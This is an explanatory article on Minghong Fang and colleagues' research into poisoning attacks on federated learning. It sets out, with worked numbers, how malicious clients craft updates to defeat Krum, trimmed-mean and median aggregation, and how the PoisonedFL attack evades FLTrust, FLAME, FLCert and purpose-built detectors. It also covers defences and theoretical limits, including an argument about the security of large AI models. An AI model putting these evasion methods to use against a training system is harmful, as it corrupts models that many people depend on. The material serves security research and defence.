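# Minghong Fang's poisoning research and what it implies for machine-learning security and AI safety

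## What is federated learning, and what has Fang studied about it?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. Each participant, or *client*, trains the model on its own data and sends the resulting changes to a central *server*, which combines them to update the shared model. Minghong Fang, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, studies how malicious clients can disrupt this process and how a server might withstand them. In *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) showed that a minority of malicious clients could do serious damage even when the server used formulas designed to resist them. They presented the paper at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2020.

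The method and its name come from Google. McMahan, Moore and colleagues proposed it for phones in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). Phones hold photographs and typed text that would be good training data, but people may not want to hand them over. Typed messages also differ from text that is easy to collect elsewhere, such as Wikipedia, and they need no labelling, since a model's prediction of the next word can be checked against the word the person typed. Zhang, Ramage and colleagues wrote in *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) that Gboard, Google's Android keyboard, was among the first of the company's products to use the method.

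Clients can be organisations as well as phones. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), a survey of the field, distinguishes "cross-device" training, which draws on a population of up to ten billion phones and other devices, from "cross-silo" training, which typically involves 2 to 100 organisations. Hospitals have trained models on their separate medical records in this second way, and banks have trained fraud detectors.

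### One training round

A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine its predictions, and training changes them bit by bit to improve those predictions. In federated learning this happens in rounds, which Avent and colleagues divide into five steps. In the keyboard example, the server first selects some of the phones that are idle, charging and on Wi-Fi. It sends them the current parameters and a small training program. Each phone runs the program on its owner's stored text to compute an *update*, a list of numbers giving the size and direction of the change to each parameter that would make the model better at predicting that owner's typing. The server collects the updates and combines them using a formula called the *aggregation rule*. Finally, it applies the combined update to the shared model.

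The usual aggregation rule is an average, in which clients with more data count for more. If client *k* sends update u<sub>k</sub> after training on n<sub>k</sub> examples, and the *m* clients in the round hold N examples between them, the server computes

(n₁u₁ + n₂u₂ + … + nₘuₘ) / N

When every client holds the same amount of data, this is the ordinary mean. In some systems, clients send the whole retrained model instead of just the change to it, but Fang and colleagues note that the two are equivalent for the rules below.

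*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a Japanese-language model that Google trained for Gboard by this method. Each round used 6,500 phones, and 3,000 rounds took 38 days. Of the 35.5 million phones available at some point, 8.5 million contributed.

Google has since put a different system into production. As Daly and colleagues describe it, a phone encrypts its training data and uploads it to Google's servers, where training runs inside protected hardware that hides the data from the people operating it. Google still calls this federated learning, under a definition it revised in 2024, but the phone no longer computes an update. The 2020 paper assumes the original arrangement.

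### Why the average fails

Because the server has no access to the clients' data, it is hard to check whether an update came from honest training. McMahan and colleagues listed clients that "send corrupted updates" among the practical issues a real system would face, but left them outside the scope of their paper.

Computer scientists use the word *Byzantine* for a component that may behave in any way at all, through malfunction or malice. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single Byzantine client can dictate the result of any average. The proof is one line of algebra. Suppose that the server takes the plain mean of *m* updates and that the attacker, who is client *m*, wants the result to be U. The attacker sends

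m·U − (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₘ₋₁)

When a server averages the updates from *m* clients, an attacker who knows the honest updates can make the average equal any value U by sending *m*U minus the sum of the honest updates. For example, suppose a model has one parameter and four honest clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4, which average 1.1. A fifth client who wants to change the average to −10 sends 5 × (−10) − 4.4 = −54.4.

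Such precision requires knowledge of everyone else's update. Blanchard and colleagues assume their attacker has this knowledge, though few real attackers would. A less informed attacker can still send a number so large that the other contributions hardly matter. Having 6,499 honest phones in the round gives little protection, because the attacker can simply send a number some thousands of times larger. A cap on the size of each update would stop this crude attack, but Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) point out in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* that a few malicious clients can do significant damage with moderate values, which are also harder to detect.

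### Krum, trimmed mean and median

A *Byzantine-robust* aggregation rule is designed to work even when some clients send arbitrary updates. Three such rules matter most for Fang's research.

Blanchard and colleagues proposed the first, Krum, named after a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine Empire. Krum selects one update instead of averaging them all. Each update can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per parameter. An obvious way to choose is to take the point with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, which works against one malicious client but can be defeated by two. One sends a point far away, which pulls the group's centre towards it, and the other sends a point at the displaced centre, which is then selected.

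Krum avoids this by counting only near neighbours. If at most *c* of the *m* clients are malicious, the server computes for each update uᵢ

score(i) = sum of ‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖² over the m − c − 2 updates uⱼ nearest to uᵢ

where ‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖ is the straight-line distance between the two. The update with the lowest score becomes the combined update, and the server discards the rest. A malicious update can still win, but only if it lies close to others, some of them honest, and the hope is that this limits the harm.

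Krum comes with a proof that the selected update will point, on average, in the same general direction as the true one. The proof requires 2*c* + 2 < *m*, which allows up to 48 malicious clients out of 100. It also requires honest updates to agree closely: their typical scatter around the true update, multiplied by a factor that depends on *m* and *c*, must be smaller than the length of the true update. For 100 clients with 20 malicious, the default setting in the 2020 paper, the factor is about 36. Clients can reduce the scatter by computing each update from more examples, but halving it takes four times as many.

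The other two rules, both from Yin and colleagues, treat each parameter separately. For a given parameter the server puts the *m* proposed values in order. Under the median rule it takes the middle value, or the mean of the middle two if *m* is even. Under the trimmed mean it drops the β largest and the β smallest values and averages what remains:

(sum of the m − 2β middle values) / (m − 2β)

The number β must be at least *c*, because otherwise the malicious clients could all send extreme values on the same side and some would remain after trimming. Either way, the combined update may not match any single client's, whereas Krum returns one client's update unchanged.

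In the five-client example, with c = β = 1, all three rules give 1.0, close to the honest average of 1.1. Krum doesn't select −54.4 because it is far from the other values, the trimmed mean drops it as the lowest value, and the median uses only the middle value.

Yin and colleagues also worked out how much accuracy this protection costs. If each client holds *n* examples, the error in the parameters learned with the trimmed mean is at most of the order of

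c/(m√n) + 1/√(mn)

The first term is the error that malicious clients add, and it grows with their share, c/m. The second is the ordinary statistical error from having only *mn* examples in total. Apart from constant and logarithmic factors, no method can do better on "strongly convex" problems, where the error forms a single bowl with one lowest point. Neural networks generally lack that shape. The median has an extra term of order 1/n, which matters little once each client has plenty of data.

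Other rules build on these. Bulyan, which the 2020 paper also examines, runs Krum repeatedly and then applies a variant of the trimmed mean to the updates Krum selected. MultiKrum extends Krum, and practitioners often prefer it because it performs better in experiments. It had no proof of robustness until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues supplied one in *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026).

### Uneven data

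The proofs for Krum, the trimmed mean and the median all assume that honest clients draw their data from the same source, so their updates differ only by chance. Data from phones does not fit that assumption. One person's typing does not represent everyone's, as McMahan and colleagues stressed from the start, and some people type far more than others. Researchers call such data *non-IID*, short for "not independent and identically distributed".

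This makes it harder for a robust rule to tell malicious updates from honest ones. An honest phone whose owner writes in an uncommon dialect may send an update far from the rest, and the server may then discard it, along with what the model could have learned about that dialect. And the more the honest updates differ from one another, the easier it is for a malicious update to pass as honest.

Fang and colleagues distributed training data unevenly among the clients in their simulations. They divided 100 clients into one group per class (ten groups for images of handwritten digits) and assigned each training image to the group matching its label with probability *p*. At their default of *p* = 0.5, half of all the sevens went to the same ten clients, compared with a tenth under an even split.

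### Kinds of attack and of malicious client

An attacker can interfere with the training at two points. In *data poisoning*, the attacker corrupts the examples, and the client then trains on them as usual. A simple version is label flipping. In the digit experiments, the attacker relabels every 0 as a 9, every 1 as an 8, and so on. In *model poisoning*, the attacker writes the update directly and sends it in place of an honestly trained one. This gives the attacker at least as much freedom, since a model poisoner could also send any update that bad data could produce. It also takes more access, because the attacker needs control of what the client sends to the server, whereas a person can corrupt a keyboard's training data just by typing nonsense.

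Attackers also differ in their goals. An *untargeted* attack makes the model fail on inputs in general, until it is no longer worth using. Fang and colleagues study this kind, and suggest that a company might use it against a competitor. A *targeted* attack makes the model fail only on inputs the attacker chooses. One variety, the backdoor, makes the model misclassify any input that contains a certain trigger, such as a small patch added to an image. The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls untargeted attacks "availability poisoning" and classifies backdoors separately. It adds that routine monitoring of a model's accuracy will usually reveal an untargeted attack, because the damage is so broad, but that targeted attacks are notoriously hard to defend against.

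An attacker can get malicious clients into the training by taking over real ones, for instance by infecting phones with malware, or by inventing *fake clients* and registering them with the server. The 2020 paper allows for both and calls both "compromised". Real clients are more useful to the attacker because they hold genuine data, from which the attacker can work out what an honest update would look like, while a fake client has only the data that the attacker can find for it.

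### Minghong Fang

Fang is the first author of the 2020 paper, which he wrote with Xiaoyu Cao, Jinyuan Jia and Neil Zhenqiang Gong. According to a note on its first page, Fang and Cao contributed equally, and Fang did the research under Gong's supervision. At the time, Fang was at Iowa State University and the other three were at Duke. He earned his doctorate at Ohio State University, according to *Toward Secure Federated Learning*, the University of Louisville's notice of a talk he gave there as a faculty candidate. Gong's list of former group members at Duke shows that Fang was a postdoctoral researcher from 2022 to 2024 and then became a tenure-track assistant professor of computer science and engineering at Louisville.

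Most of the publications listed in *Minghong Fang*, his entry in the computer-science bibliography dblp, concern poisoning. He started with attacks on recommender systems, the software that suggests products or films, in papers from 2018 and 2020. In 2021 he published on attacks and defences in crowdsourcing, where a system combines answers from many people. In federated learning he has also worked on both attacks and defences, often at the same time. In 2019 he co-authored a defence based on the coordinate-wise median, and later that year he and his colleagues posted the paper that attacked the median rule. Since 2025 he has also worked on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model looks up documents before it answers and an attacker can plant false ones. dblp lists no paper by Fang alone, so "Fang's work" always means joint work, and many of the papers have a different first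 author.

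## How did the 2020 attack defeat rules that had been proved robust?

Krum, the trimmed mean and the median all limit how far malicious clients can move the model in a single round. In the attack by Fang and colleagues, the malicious clients move the model as far as the rule allows every round, in the direction that undoes its learning, and the damage builds up over hundreds of rounds.

### The attacker's goal

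In each round, the attacker looks for the malicious updates that maximise

s<sup>T</sup>(w − w′)

Here w is the list of the model's parameters after the round if every client were honest, and w′ is the same list after the attack. The list s has one sign per parameter: +1 if the parameter would have risen in an honest round and −1 if it would have fallen. The T means multiplying s and the difference w − w′ entry by entry and adding up the products. The total is large when, compared with an honest round, the attack leaves lower values for parameters that should have risen and higher values for those that should have fallen.

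The signs matter a great deal for two of the three rules. Fang and colleagues also tried an attack that pushed the parameters as far as possible in either direction, without using the signs. Against the trimmed mean, it left the model's error rate, the share of test inputs it gets wrong, at 0.10, no worse than without an attack, while the version with signs raised it to 0.52. Against the median, the error rate was 0.12 without the signs and 0.29 with them. Krum did badly against both versions.

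### Attacking Krum

With 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, Krum scores each update by its distances to its 78 nearest neighbours. The attacker wants Krum to select −λs, an update that moves every parameter by the same amount λ in the wrong direction. The other 19 malicious clients send almost identical updates. These 19 are among the 78 nearest neighbours of −λs and add almost nothing to its score, so only its distances to 59 honest updates count, whereas an honest update has no such cluster around it.

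The attacker then needs the largest λ at which Krum still selects the malicious update. Fang and colleagues derived an upper limit for λ from the distances between the honest updates. The attacker starts at that limit, runs Krum, and halves λ until Krum selects the malicious update. This search can stop at little more than half the best possible value, so a finer search might do more damage.

The limit on λ is higher when honest updates are further apart. Krum measures how far an update lies from the others, but not in which direction. Much of the scatter among honest updates cancels out over time because it points in many directions, whereas the malicious displacement opposes learning in every round.

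### Attacking the trimmed mean and the median

Suppose ten clients, two of them malicious, each send a value for one parameter, and the server drops the two highest and two lowest values and averages the rest. The eight honest clients send 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.8. If the other two were honest, they would send 0.4 and 0.5, and the server would average 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6 to get 0.45.

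The parameter is due to rise, so the attacker tries to hold it down by having both malicious clients send values just below 0.1. The server drops these as the two lowest, drops 0.7 and 0.8 as the two highest, and averages the values from 0.1 to 0.6 to get 0.35. The malicious values lower the average even though the server discards them, because it would otherwise have dropped 0.1 and 0.2 as the two lowest.

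The effect grows when the honest clients' values vary more. If they send −0.4, −0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3, the honest result is still 0.45, but the same attack lowers it to about 0.22. If the original eight values were spread five times as widely around the same centre, the attack would lower the result to −0.05, and the parameter would move in the wrong direction.

Only the order of the values matters here, so in the first example, sending −1,000,000 would do no more damage than sending 0.09. Fang and colleagues keep the malicious values close to the honest range to make them harder to detect. They show that no other choice of values does better against the trimmed mean, and they use the same values against the median. The median falls from 0.45 to 0.35 in the first example and to 0.3 in the second.

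### What the attacker needs to know

These calculations assume "full knowledge", meaning that the attacker sees every honest update. Fang and colleagues regard this as unrealistic and use it to estimate the worst case. In their "partial knowledge" version, the attacker sees only the updates that the 20 clients it controls would have sent without the attack.

The attacker averages those 20 updates to guess which way each parameter will move. In one test with 100 clients, the guess was right for 76% of the parameters. Against the trimmed mean, the attacker also uses the 20 updates to estimate the spread of honest values, then sends values three to four standard deviations from the average on the harmful side. Against Krum, the attacker first runs Krum itself on the 20 honest updates, adding copies of the malicious update until Krum selects one.

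### The experiments

Fang and colleagues simulated 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and all 100 took part in every round. They used four datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), tissue images from patients with colorectal cancer (CH-MNIST) and cell measurements used to diagnose breast cancer. They trained neural networks on all four. They also trained a logistic regression on the digits. This simpler model gives each class a score by multiplying every pixel by a parameter and adding up the results. The simulated server was given the exact number of malicious clients, which a real server would not have.

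The table gives the error rate without an attack, followed by the error rate under the partial-knowledge attack.

| Data and model | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 0.14 → 0.72 | 0.12 → 0.23 | 0.13 → 0.19 |
| MNIST, neural network | 0.11 → 0.75 | 0.06 → 0.14 | 0.06 → 0.28 |
| Fashion-MNIST, neural network | 0.16 → 0.90 | 0.10 → 0.26 | 0.09 → 0.21 |
| CH-MNIST, neural network | 0.29 → 0.73 | 0.17 → 0.69 | 0.17 → 0.57 |
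| Breast cancer, neural network | 0.03 → 0.17 | 0.02 → 0.14 | 0.03 → 0.17 |

On the digit and clothing images, the attack damaged Krum far more than the other two rules. Krum's error rate on Fashion-MNIST reached 0.90, the same as guessing at random among ten classes. With the trimmed mean, the neural network still classified 86% of digits correctly, but on the tissue images the trimmed mean did nearly as badly as Krum.

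The trimmed mean and the median also did better than no defence. In a separate test on 6,000 digits, the attack designed for the trimmed mean raised the error rate from 0.10 to 0.54 when the server used a plain average. With the trimmed mean it rose from 0.12 to 0.27, and with the median from 0.13 to 0.19. Krum's error rate rose from 0.23 to 0.85 under the attack designed for Krum.

The server can reduce some of the damage by keeping the best model from any round instead of the last one. This lowers the MNIST neural network's error rate under the median from 0.28 to 0.11, but under Krum the error rate was still 0.69. These results are somewhat optimistic, because Fang and colleagues let the server pick the best model using the test data.

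The attack became effective only when malicious clients made up more than about 10–15% of the total. It also depended on a good guess about which rule the server used. Updates designed for Krum raised the error rate under the trimmed mean only from 0.12 to 0.15, and updates designed for the trimmed mean had no effect on Krum's error rate. The Krum attack had a larger effect on Bulyan, which is built on Krum, raising its error rate from 0.14 to 0.36 even though Bulyan's proof allows for up to 24 malicious clients in 100.

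Data poisoning did much less damage. Flipping labels barely harmed the MNIST neural network under Krum and the trimmed mean, though it raised the error rate under the median to 0.16. Fang and colleagues also used the best untargeted method then available to generate 240 poisoned digits, which took ten days on one graphics card. These digits raised the error rate by at most 0.02 under any of the three rules.

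### Two attempted defences

Fang and colleagues then tested two defences against their own attack. They gave the server 100 labelled test images and had it build two models for every client, one with that client's update and one without it. Under Error Rate based Rejection (ERR), the server throws out the 20 updates that most increase the error rate on those images. Loss Function based Rejection (LFR) works the same way but uses the loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce. The loss reflects small changes in the model's confidence even when its answers stay the same.

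With logistic regression, LFR fully reversed the effect of the attack designed for the trimmed mean. It returned the error rate to its level without an attack, from 0.23 to 0.12 under the trimmed mean and from 0.19 to 0.13 under the median. ERR only reduced the trimmed mean's error rate to 0.21. Neither test stopped the Krum attack. The error rate fell from 0.72 to 0.62 with ERR, to 0.58 with LFR, and to 0.48 when the server rejected every update that either test flagged. This is probably because the malicious updates are near-copies of one another. If the server leaves one out, Krum can select another that produces an equally bad model, so no single update appears to be at fault.

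Both defences can also raise the error rate by throwing out honest updates. When the server used the median against the trimmed-mean attack, ERR raised it from 0.19 to 0.25.

### Why the proofs did not protect the models

None of these results contradicts a theorem. With 100 clients holding 600 digits each, 20 of them malicious, Yin and colleagues' bound on the parameter error under the trimmed mean is about 0.012 times an unspecified constant, so the actual limit could be 0.012 or 1.2. The bound describes how the error shrinks as clients collect more data and does not give the accuracy of a particular model.

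The proofs also make assumptions about the loss that neural networks generally do not meet. Fang and colleagues included logistic regression because it does meet them, yet the attack still raised Krum's error rate from 0.14 to 0.72. The data in that test were unevenly distributed among the clients, a case the proofs exclude. But the attack also worked in the test on 6,000 digits, where the clients received their examples at random.

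Krum's proof also requires honest updates to vary little compared with the size of the true update. This condition almost certainly failed in the rounds where Krum kept selecting the malicious update, since that update points the wrong way. The condition becomes harder to meet as training goes on, because the true update shrinks towards zero near the best parameters while the honest updates still vary.

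Even a tight bound on the change in parameters would not guarantee a small change in the error rate, as Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) point out in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*. In logistic regression on MNIST, for example, each class has 784 parameters, one per pixel. Raising all of one class's parameters by 0.01 moves the model a straight-line distance of only 0.28, but it adds 1.5 to that class's score for any image with 150 fully bright pixels, which can be enough to change the model's answer.

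### What a certified defence guarantees

A certified defence avoids this gap because its proof guarantees a minimum accuracy on test inputs under any attack by up to a stated number of malicious clients. Xie and colleagues describe one called FLCert, which trains several models on different subsets of the clients and combines their predictions on each input by vote.

Suppose the server divides 100 clients into 20 groups of five, each group trains its own model, and the models vote on the answer. One malicious client can corrupt only one vote, so if 18 models vote for "7" and two for "1", the answer stays "7" with up to seven malicious clients. Ten malicious clients in ten different groups control half the votes, and then the server cannot guarantee any answer. Smaller groups would give more votes and so tolerate more malicious clients, but each model would learn from less data and make more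 mistakes. Xie and colleagues consider the main weakness of certified defences to be that the guaranteed accuracy falls to zero at moderate numbers of malicious clients, though the real accuracy may be higher.

Better engineering may not remove this weakness entirely. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a general but unproven limit on defences. Under the conjecture, if the most efficient learner needs *n* clean examples to classify an input correctly, no defence can tolerate more than about *N/n* poisoned examples in a training set of *N*. Inputs that are harder to learn would therefore be easier to attack.

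### Limits that apply to every rule

Researchers have proved other limits. In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) start from the problem that a server cannot tell a malicious client from an honest one with unusual data.

*On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022) makes this precise with a proof. Suppose 80 clients send −1, 20 send +1, and the server knows that 20 of the 100 are malicious. If the malicious clients are the ones that sent +1, the honest average is −1. If they are among those that sent −1, then 60 honest clients sent −1 and 20 sent +1, so the honest average is −0.5. The server receives the same 100 numbers in both cases and must give the same answer, so its answer is wrong by at least 0.25 in at least one case.

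Karimireddy and colleagues prove the corresponding result for training. Whatever method the server uses, there are problems on which the trained model's loss exceeds the best possible by at least the order of

δζ²/μ

where δ is the share of malicious clients, ζ² measures how much the honest clients' true updates differ, and μ measures how steeply the loss curves around its lowest point. Training for longer does not help. If the data are even, ζ is zero and this limit disappears.

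Their experiments show how badly uneven data can affect the older rules. On digit data with some classes much rarer than others and no malicious clients, accuracy was 99% with a plain average, 90% with Krum and 80% with the median. In another test, five of 25 clients were malicious and only copied one honest client. The copies were genuine updates, so no filter could have identified them as false. Accuracy fell to 37% with Krum and 64% with the median, compared with 93% with plain averaging.

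Karimireddy and colleagues propose *bucketing* as a remedy, in which the server averages the updates in small random groups before applying the robust rule. This makes the rule's inputs more alike. With groups of two, it raised accuracy under the copying attack to 53% for Krum and 79% for the median. But one malicious update can spoil a whole group, so groups of two can double the malicious share of the inputs. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) adds that an unlucky grouping may not reduce the differences at all, which leaves some rounds open to attack.

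According to *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (2024), corrupted training data can, in the worst case, force errors of the same order as crafted updates can, even though label flipping did little in the 2020 experiments. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) finds that arbitrary updates still do more harm than poisoned data to a model's performance on new inputs.

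### Do these limits make large models unsafe?

El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that training a model is unlikely to be easier to secure than averaging, because training consists largely of averaging many people's contributions. Large models also learn from very different people, some of them malicious, and have enormous numbers of parameters. They calculate that if one user in a thousand is malicious and the model has a trillion parameters, the squared error in the average cannot be brought below a million.

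That figure is a total over a trillion parameters, and it corresponds to a typical error of only 0.001 in each, where the users' own values are around 1. An error of that size could be harmless or disastrous, depending on its direction, and the theorem about averages does not show which. The argument supports the claim that no method can guarantee an accurate average in every case, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that every accurate large model must be insecure.

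Three of the same researchers later criticised the existing theory themselves. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, call the established lower bounds for uneven data "essentially vacuous" because they match experiments so poorly. The earlier theory assumed a fixed ceiling on how much honest updates differ, and this fails even for fitting a straight line to data. Allouah and colleagues let the differences grow with the size of the average update, at a rate B. Their calculated errors are much closer to what happens in practice, but the tolerable share of malicious clients turns out to be smaller. It must satisfy

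c/m < 1/(2 + B²)

which is below the usual limit of one half whenever B is above zero. When they gave each client digits of only one class, Krum, the trimmed mean and the median all failed once more than a quarter of the clients were malicious, even with an extra step to make the updates more alike.

If a single model can suit all the honest clients at once, their updates all shrink to zero at the same parameters, and a malicious update becomes easy to spot late in training. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that the error floor then disappears, provided that the malicious share is small enough, and they expect most large neural networks to be able to suit all the honest clients. This is plausible for digits, since people agree on what a 7 looks like. El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that language is different because people would finish a sentence such as "vaccines are" in incompatible ways,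 and more data from each of them would not remove the disagreement.

Newer methods still leave some error when clients' data are uneven. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, show that clients can eliminate the error from random sampling by averaging their updates over several rounds, but that the error from uneven data is unavoidable for the methods they study. Their analysis excludes defences in which the server uses its own clean data to judge clients' updates. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) reaches a similar result for a more recent training algorithm, whose error bound includes a term for uneven data that tuning alone cannot remove.

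## Have defences caught up with the attacks?

Several defences now stop the 2020 attack, but newer attacks have defeated many of them. Fang helped design the defence FLTrust in 2020, then in 2024 an attack that broke it, and in 2025 another defence, FoundationFL.

### FLTrust

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020) argue in *FLTrust* that Krum, the trimmed mean and the median fail because they compare clients' updates only with one another. Any client could be malicious, so the server has nothing trustworthy to measure the updates against.

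Under FLTrust, the server collects its own small, clean dataset, typically 100 labelled examples. In each round it trains on these examples as a client would, producing an update, u₀. The two defences in the 2020 paper used such data only to reject updates, whereas FLTrust uses it to weight and resize all of them.

The weight, or *trust score*, depends on the angle θᵢ between a client's update uᵢ and the server's:

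tᵢ = max(0, cos θᵢ)

An update in exactly the server's direction scores 1, and an update at a right angle or more scores 0. The server then stretches or shrinks every update to the length of its own and takes the weighted average:

(t₁v₁ + … + tₘvₘ) / (t₁ + … + tₘ), where vᵢ = uᵢ × ‖u₀‖/‖uᵢ‖

Suppose a model has two parameters and the server's own update is (5, 0). An honest client sends (4, 3), one attacker sends (−500, 0) and another sends (30, −40). The first attacker's update points the opposite way from the server's, so it scores 0 and has no effect. The server scales the second attacker's update down to (3, −4), which scores 0.6, against 0.8 for the honest client's. The combined update is about (3.6, 0). The second attacker gained nothing by sending large numbers, but still cancelled the honest client's change to the second parameter.

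In the main experiments, 20% of the clients were malicious. On unevenly distributed digits, the attack designed for the trimmed mean raised the error rate to 0.23 under the trimmed mean and 0.43 under the median, but only to 0.06 under FLTrust. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the error rate was 0.72 under the trimmed mean, 0.75 under the median and 0.20 under FLTrust, compared with 0.16 for plain averaging without an attack.

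Cao and colleagues also tailored an attack to FLTrust by putting its formula into the 2020 optimisation problem, and they gave the attacker full knowledge. On all six datasets, FLTrust's error rate under this attack stayed within 0.04 of plain averaging's error rate without an attack. Depending on the dataset, FLTrust could withstand the attack even when 40–60% of clients were malicious, whereas the trimmed mean cannot work once half the clients are malicious.

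The clients' data still improve the model. FLTrust had an error rate of 0.05 when there was no attack, compared with 0.21 for a model that the server trained only on its own 100 images of digits.

FLTrust's main limitation is that the server's clean data must resemble the clients' data. On the unevenly distributed digits, the error rate under attack stayed at or below 0.08 when up to 40% of the server's examples came from a single class. At 80%, the tailored attack raised it to 0.90. When all the examples came from one class, the error rate was 0.80 even without an attack.

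Cao and colleagues acknowledge that FLTrust may also fail if the server's dataset is poisoned, which could happen if its examples come from the internet or an insider tampers with them. They suggest that a company have its employees produce the data, and say that Google had its staff type with Gboard to do this. Their theorem covers any number of malicious clients, but it assumes that the loss is shaped like a single bowl. It also assumes that the server's data and every client's data come from the same source, so it excludes uneven data, as the earlier proofs did.

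FLTrust also needs a server. In 2024, Fang and several co-authors published a defence for decentralised federated learning, in which clients exchange models directly, with no server to hold clean data.

### PoisonedFL

Xie and colleagues found that the 2020 attack can lose its effect over a long training run. The direction that opposes learning is fairly stable at first. In a test on digits with the trimmed mean, only about 10% of the parameters changed direction between rounds during roughly the first 1,000 rounds, and the error rate was high. Later, more than 40% changed direction each round, so the malicious changes largely cancelled out and the model recovered.

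Their own attack, PoisonedFL, always pushes the model in the same direction. At the start, the attacker randomly chooses whether to push each parameter up or down. The direction does not have to oppose learning, because moving a model far enough in a random direction ruins it.

PoisonedFL uses only fake clients, and the attacker knows neither the honest updates nor which defence the server uses. But the server sends the current model to every client, including the fake ones, so the attacker can see how the model changes. The attacker uses these changes to decide how large the malicious updates should be:

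1. The attacker subtracts an estimate of the fake clients' contribution from the model's latest change. What remains is a rough guess at the honest updates, and the attacker copies the relative sizes of their entries.
2. The attacker sets the overall length of the malicious update in proportion to the length of the model's latest change, starting at eight times that length.
3. The attacker counts how many parameters have moved in the chosen direction over the past 50 rounds. If the defence is removing the malicious updates, only about half should match. If the number of matches is too high to be plausible by chance, the attacker keeps the same strength. Otherwise the attacker reduces it by 30%.

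In a model with 10,000 parameters, about 5,000 would match by chance, and the probability of 5,120 or more matching is below 1%. The attacker can therefore tell from even a small excess of matches with the chosen direction that the updates are getting through.

Xie and colleagues simulated 1,200 genuine clients and 240 fake ones, a sixth of the total. They tested plain averaging and eight defences on five datasets. PoisonedFL raised the error rate by 15.84 to 90.67 percentage points, and in 29 of the 45 combinations the model did about as badly as random guessing or worse. The table shows error rates on MNIST. For the 2020 attack, the attacker knew every honest update and the server's rule.

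| Defence | No attack | 2020 attack | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.89 |
| Median | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.86 |
| MultiKrum | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.75 |
| FLTrust | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.89 |
| FLAME | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.89 |
| FLCert | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.88 |

FLAME groups updates by direction, discards the outliers, limits the length of the rest and adds noise. FLCert, the certified defence based on voting, has a proof that does not apply once fake clients have reached all ten of its groups. 240 fake clients almost certainly would reach them all, so FLCert's failure does not contradict the proof. FLTrust probably failed because it gives some weight to any update whose direction is less than 90 degrees from the server's. Malicious updates in a fixed random direction will meet that condition in many rounds, and their small effects add up.

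The attack was weaker in some tests. On a dataset of shopping records, it raised FLAME's error rate only from 0.12 to 0.28, and it did less damage than the 2020 attack when the server used the trimmed mean (an error rate of 0.54 against 0.70). On CIFAR-10, MultiKrum and FLAME withstood the attack when there were only 5 fake clients for every 100 genuine ones, but the other defences failed.

Xie and colleagues then designed defences specifically against PoisonedFL. In one, the server counts how often the entries in each client's update change sign between rounds. PoisonedFL's entries never change sign, while honest clients' often do, so the server could identify the fake clients, remove them and retrain the model. To evade this defence, the attacker flipped the signs of a random fraction of entries in each round and made those entries tiny, so they had almost no effect on the model. When the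 attacker flipped more than about 8% of the signs, the server detected none of the fake clients and the attack still worked.

A second detector looked for clients whose updates were too similar, since all the fake clients send the same update. The attacker defeated it by adding different random noise to each copy, and the error rate was still around 0.90. A third defence shrank the model's total change to a preset length after training. This lowered the error rate, but it remained high because shrinking the change does not alter its direction.

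Each of these exchanges ended before the defender could respond to the latest attack. For example, a server that knew about the tiny flipped entries could ignore them when counting sign changes, but the paper does not test that response.

### FoundationFL

In *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?*, Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues (2025) argue that the existing trimmed mean and median rules are good enough if the server first makes the updates more alike. They also criticise defences that need clean data, including Fang's own FLTrust, because a server rarely has information about how its clients' data are distributed and holding clean data may compromise privacy.

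Their method, FoundationFL, adds copies of one client's update to the updates the clients sent. To choose the update, the server makes one list of the highest value any client sent for each parameter and another of the lowest. Each update's score is its distance from the nearer of these two lists, and the server picks the update with the highest score. With 100 clients, it adds 50 copies of this update and applies the trimmed mean or the median to all 150 updates.

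In the earlier example, eight honest clients send widely spread values between −0.4 and 1.3, and two malicious clients lower the trimmed mean from 0.45 to about 0.22. FoundationFL picks the honest value 0.4 and adds five copies of it, which raises the result to 0.30. The copies reduce the influence of the extreme values, but the attack still has some effect.

FoundationFL did much better in experiments than this example suggests. With 20% of clients malicious, the attack designed for the trimmed mean produced an error rate on MNIST of 0.27 under the ordinary trimmed mean and 0.05 with FoundationFL, the same as without an attack. On CIFAR-10, FoundationFL reduced the error rate from 0.79 to 0.25. Its error rate on MNIST was no higher than 0.12 with up to 45% of clients malicious. At 50%, the Krum attack raised that rate to 0.64 when FoundationFL used the trimmed mean and 0.27 when it used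 the median.

FoundationFL's convergence theorem assumes that the server produces the added updates from a clean dataset drawn from the same source as the clients' data, whereas the actual algorithm copies an update from a client who may be malicious. Fang and colleagues say that they make this assumption only for the theoretical analysis, but the proof still relies on the kind of clean data that FoundationFL is meant to do without. The theorem also assumes a strongly convex loss, which neural networks lack.

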